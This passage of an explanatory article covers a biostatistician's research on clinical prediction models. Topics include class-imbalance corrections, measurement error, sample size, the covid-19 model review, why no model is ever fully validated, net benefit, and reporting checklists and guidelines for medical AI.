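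Recalibrating the models after balancing mostly corrected the average risk in the 24 simulated scenarios, each run 2,000 times, but balancing still brought no benefit, and some of the rebalanced models remained overfitted. Balancing by discarding patients was especially wasteful. In one scenario it left about 50 of 2,500 patients for a model with 24 predictors. The study covered only logistic regression. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025), with van Smeden as last author, extended it to machine learning. In every scenario, the models without balancing were calibrated as well as the balanced models or better, and recalibration could not always correct the balanced ones.

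### Errors and gaps in the data

All of these calculations assume that the recorded values are correct. While in Leiden, van Smeden studied the effects of measurement error with Rolf Groenwold, an epidemiologist there, and Timothy Lash of Emory University in the United States. In a 2020 article on "five myths" about measurement error, they rejected the belief that a large enough study makes up for poor measurement. If random error in a blood pressure reading varies as much as true blood pressure does between patients, the coefficient for blood pressure in a simple linear regression will approach half its true value, and even a million patients will only make the wrong answer more precise. Another myth is that error always weakens an association, so any effect a study finds must be real and probably larger. But when a researcher adjusts for a badly measured variable, the adjustment is incomplete,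 and the effect of another variable can look too large. A prediction model can still work with a noisy predictor as long as doctors measure it in the same noisy way, but its calibration may suffer at a hospital with better equipment.

Missing values can also increase the number of patients a study needs. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), including Riley and Collins but not van Smeden, simulated this effect in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*. The standard formula gave a required sample size of 897 patients. When 60% of the patients lacked at least one predictor value, it could take twice that number to get a model as dependable as one built on complete data, even with multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible ones. Martin and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study, including its missing data. For researchers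 who can't, they offer a new rule of thumb, which is to divide the formula's sample size by the share of patients with complete data.

Their results also show a limit of the original criterion, which aims for a calibration slope of 0.9 on average, while individual studies vary around that average. With complete data and exactly 897 patients, the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was only 53%. The published minimum is therefore lenient, and Riley and colleagues had urged researchers to use more patients if they could.

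### Uncertainty for individual patients

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that much of the uncertainty about a single patient remains even with a very large sample. Van Smeden is not an author of this paper either, but Wynants and Van Calster are, and Van Calster was by then also affiliated with the Julius Center.

They used thousands of models to predict the risk of cancer for each of 100 women with an ovarian tumour. They first varied only the sample used to build each model. With samples of 400 patients, slightly more than the 359 that the Riley criteria required, the middle 95% of each woman's predictions spanned 22 percentage points on average. With 10,000 patients, the average span fell to 4 points.

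They then also varied the type of algorithm, the definition of tumour size, the handling of missing values, and whether the data came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö, which are choices that readers of a published model usually don't see. That made 594 variants, each built on 100 different samples. Even with 10,000 patients, the average span was 39 points, and for one woman it was 99. If doctors operated at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models would lead to a different decision for a given woman than the majority would, compared with 12% with 400 patients. The models performed very well overall, with an average c-statistic above 0.9.

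The spread across the 594 variants may overstate the uncertainty of a well-made model's predictions, because a careful team might have rejected some of the variants. But all of them used the same six predictors, and other teams might well have picked different ones, which could have widened the spread. Barreñada and colleagues still think doctors can use such a model if it leads to better decisions across all patients. They want doctors to tell the patient how uncertain her own figure is, and to make the decision with her rather than rely on the model alone.

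## When a medical AI model has been tested well enough

### The covid-19 prediction models

Early in 2020, hospitals were short of covid-19 tests and intensive care beds, and researchers hurried to publish models that predicted who was infected or would become seriously ill. Laure Wynants, an assistant professor in Maastricht University's epidemiology department who also had a post in Van Calster's department at KU Leuven, had the idea of reviewing them all. She and van Smeden designed the study, settled disagreements between the reviewers and acted as guarantors, who answer for the accuracy of the results. Van Calster, Riley, Collins and Moons also took part.

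They made it a "living" systematic review, repeating the search and publishing updated versions. At least two reviewers independently examined each study, noted how well the model performed and rated the study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design or analysis distort the reported results. They used PROBAST for the rating, a 2019 tool with 20 questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

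In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) appraised 31 models from 27 studies and rated every one at high risk of bias. The BMJ published the first version on 7 April 2020, two weeks after the last literature search. One of the models predicted severe disease in children from two blood values. Its developers had data on 105 children, eight of them severely ill. They reported that the model classified every child correctly, but they had tested it only on those same children.

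Several teams left out patients who were still in hospital when their study ended. Suppose that of 100 patients admitted, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still there. Leaving out those 50 gives a death rate of 20%, but the final rate could be anything from 10% to 60%.

The final update appeared in 2022 and covered research published up to February 2021. By then Wynants and colleagues had found 412 studies with 731 models or validations. Because covid-19 tests were now widely available, they concentrated on the 606 that concerned prognosis, of which 381 were new models and 225 were external validations of existing ones. They rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. These were the commonest faults:

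| Fault | Share of the 606 models and validations |
|---|---|
| Too few patients | 67% |
| Incomplete or unsuitable measures of performance | 56% |
| Poor handling of missing data | 48% |
| No proper correction for overfitting | 41% |
| Neither internal nor external validation | 16% |

The median development study had 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome, so even under the old ten-events rule a model could have had only seven coefficients. Only 26% of the 606 had a calibration plot, a graph of predicted against observed risk. In 151 cases, the analysis was the only part of the study not rated at low risk of bias. Those studies had suitable patients and measurements, so better statistics could have fixed them.

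A model with a high risk of bias may still predict well, but its published performance is probably overstated, and a doctor can't tell by how much.

Wynants and colleagues found eight models promising. Four of them, the QCovid models, predict hospital admission and death from covid-19 in the general British population, separately for men and women. The PRIEST score is for patients arriving at an emergency department. The ISARIC4C Deterioration model and a model by Carr and colleagues predict whether patients in hospital will get worse, and one by Xie and colleagues predicts whether they will die. All eight still needed more testing. The QCovid models, for example, underestimated risk in high-risk patients in an external validation until researchers recalibrated them.

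Only 22 of the 225 external validations had a low risk of bias, and all 22 came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre. That study appears to be *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020), which van Smeden co-authored. It was better than most of the evidence doctors had, but they couldn't use results from one centre to judge how well the models would perform elsewhere.

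### Why no model is ever fully validated

Researchers later tested one covid-19 model, which predicts death in hospital, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 the model predicted, but the plausible range for a new hospital was 23 to 189. A team that tested the model in only one place could have found that it greatly overestimated the risk, greatly underestimated it, or got it about right.

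This is one of the examples in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), which van Smeden wrote with Van Calster, Wynants and Ewout Steyerberg, a professor in Leiden. They argue that a good result in one external validation never justifies calling a model "validated", because performance depends on the patients, the measurements and the date.

Patients differ between hospitals even when studies use the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Every model the researchers tested ranked patients more accurately at the cancer centres. A model built at a cancer centre may give misleading risks at a regional hospital.

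The mix of patients affects discrimination even if nothing is wrong with the model. If a general practitioner sent every patient with cancer and a swollen leg straight to hospital, the remaining patients would be more alike and harder to rank, so the c-statistic would fall. In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. After adjustment for differences between the patients, it was 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the drop came from the trial patients being more alike.

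Measurements differ too. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78 on images held back from training. When researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. Much of the network's apparent performance therefore came from the circumstances in which the X-ray was taken. Testing on randomly held-back images could not reveal this, because the same scanners and habits had produced both the training and test images.

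Human judgement varies as well. When 40 clinicians recorded whether women with an ovarian tumour were using hormonal therapy, the share recorded as users ranged from about 0% to 20% between clinicians. A later survey showed that some had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. The outcome a model is meant to predict can be just as uncertain. Seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. This is the same problem van Smeden dealt with in his thesis. If two hospitals label the same X-ray differently, a model can't be well calibrated at both.

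A model that works well in one hospital can become outdated. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem.

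A successful model can also make its own predictions look wrong. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients then have the complication, and the model looks badly calibrated. If researchers refitted it to the new data without accounting for the treatment, it would give similar patients a lower risk, and doctors might stop giving the treatment that protected them.

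Van Calster and colleagues therefore question some journals' requirement that every paper on a new model include an external validation, since researchers can meet it by reporting one favourable setting and leaving out the others. They also argue that fixed pass marks, such as a c-statistic above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis.

### Deciding to use a model anyway

Hospitals still have to decide whether to use a model. Van Calster and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking "But is it never good enough?" They would be reassured by a model that had done well in tens of locations, with recent data and little variation between locations, but this would not guarantee good performance in the next hospital or in later years.

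Much the same could be said of drugs, which regulators approve without proof that they work in every hospital and every future year. The comparison makes the paper's title look like a demand for certainty that medicine rarely has. It weakens the practical advice less, since regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval.

That advice starts before a model is finished. Developers with data from ten hospitals can build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once, which shows how much performance varies between hospitals. A hospital that wants to use the model should first test it on its own patients, then monitor it and update it when necessary.

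Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that local testing needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. For the swollen-leg model, that means 500 to 1,000 patients in total if 20% have a clot, and 2,000 to 4,000 if only 5% do. No single general practice could manage this. Practices could pool their data, but pooling can hide the local differences they are looking for.

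The paper gives no threshold for good enough performance, and a universal one would make little sense, because the answer depends on what doctors would do without the model. Wynants and colleagues recommend that validation studies also measure *net benefit*, which makes that comparison. With a cut-off t, the formula is

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

The practitioner in the swollen-leg example scans everyone with a risk above 8%. That choice implies that finding one clot is worth 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5 scans of patients who turn out not to have one. The following invented results are for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a clot:

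| Strategy | Clots found | Scans of patients without a clot | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan everyone | 200 | 800 | 130 |
| Use a well-calibrated model | 190 | 400 | 155 |
| Use the same model with every probability halved | 140 | 150 | 127 |

The last two rows have the same c-statistic, but the practitioner would be better off scanning everyone than using the badly calibrated version. A hospital could accept a model on these grounds without calling it validated, as long as the hospital repeated the calculation from time to time.

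Net benefit still assumes that doctors follow the model and that finding the disease helps the patient. A clinical trial can test an AI tool in actual use. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

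### Checklists and a Dutch guideline

Van Smeden has also helped turn these concerns into rules for other researchers. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what to report about a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Researchers should justify their sample size, explain how they handled missing data, describe the model fully enough for others to test it, and report its performance in important subgroups. The checklist covers only reporting, so a team can follow it carefully and still have a poor model. Van Smeden was one of 34 authors but was not in the eight-person steering group. Still, the 2023 paper clearly influenced the statement. Collins and colleagues repeat the paper's title as a statement of fact and use the word "evaluation" instead of "validation". They did not consider large language models when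 developing the checklist, but they think many of its principles apply to such models.

PROBAST+AI, the successor to the tool used in the covid-19 review, is for judging the quality of a study. Van Smeden had a larger part in this one. He was one of five people who conceived the paper, helped to design the tool and led the writing with Moons. The team also drew on the covid-19 work by surveying more than 50 of the review's authors about their experience with the old version. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The separation is useful because a team can test a carelessly built model properly, and its disappointing results are then trustworthy. Some questions deal with mistakes described earlier. For example, if developers balanced the data to correct a "class imbalance", the reviewer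 asks whether they recalibrated the model and tested it on data that had not been balanced.

The Dutch health ministry commissioned a broader guideline, *Guideline for high-quality diagnostic and prognostic applications of AI in healthcare* (Van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2021), which came out in December 2021. It is addressed to manufacturers and researchers, as well as the hospitals that buy their products and the authorities that assess them. It also describes what patients and insurers can expect from a developer. It divides the work into six phases. Van Smeden, Moons and Lotty Hooft wrote the first three, on collecting data, building the model and validating it. Ilse Kant, Hine van Os and Niels Chavannes wrote the other three, on developing the software, assessing its effect on care and using it in practice.

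All six also co-authored a review of guidance, *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022). In 72 documents, they found plenty of advice on the first three phases and much less on the last three. Monitoring and updating belong to the sixth phase, so hospitals had little guidance on the tasks that the 2023 paper recommends they do.

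### The AI Methods Lab and his public views

Van Smeden co-directs the AI Methods Lab, where UMC Utrecht works on such problems. According to UMC Utrecht, the lab advises people who develop or use medical AI, supports the hospital's other AI labs and contributes to teaching. Its research covers statistics, study design, ethics and law, and it aims to try out new methods on real clinical problems. Anne de Hond, who led the review of guidance, coordinates the lab with Wouter van Amsterdam. UMC Utrecht does not always use the language of the 2023 paper. In describing the aims of van Smeden's own research group, it advises that innovations "should be properly validated before deployment".

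Van Smeden's recent work on medical AI includes a 2025 preprint on explainable AI (methods meant to show why a model made a particular prediction) and a 2026 paper with Carriero on the preliminary appraisal of machine learning models.

In slides from 2021, van Smeden called himself "quite sceptical about AI (hype) in medicine", but he also expected "amazing things" from AI used in the right way. His objections apply to older methods too. A study cited in the 2023 paper followed models for kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models included logistic regressions as well as neural networks and other forms of machine learning, and all of them increasingly overestimated the risk.
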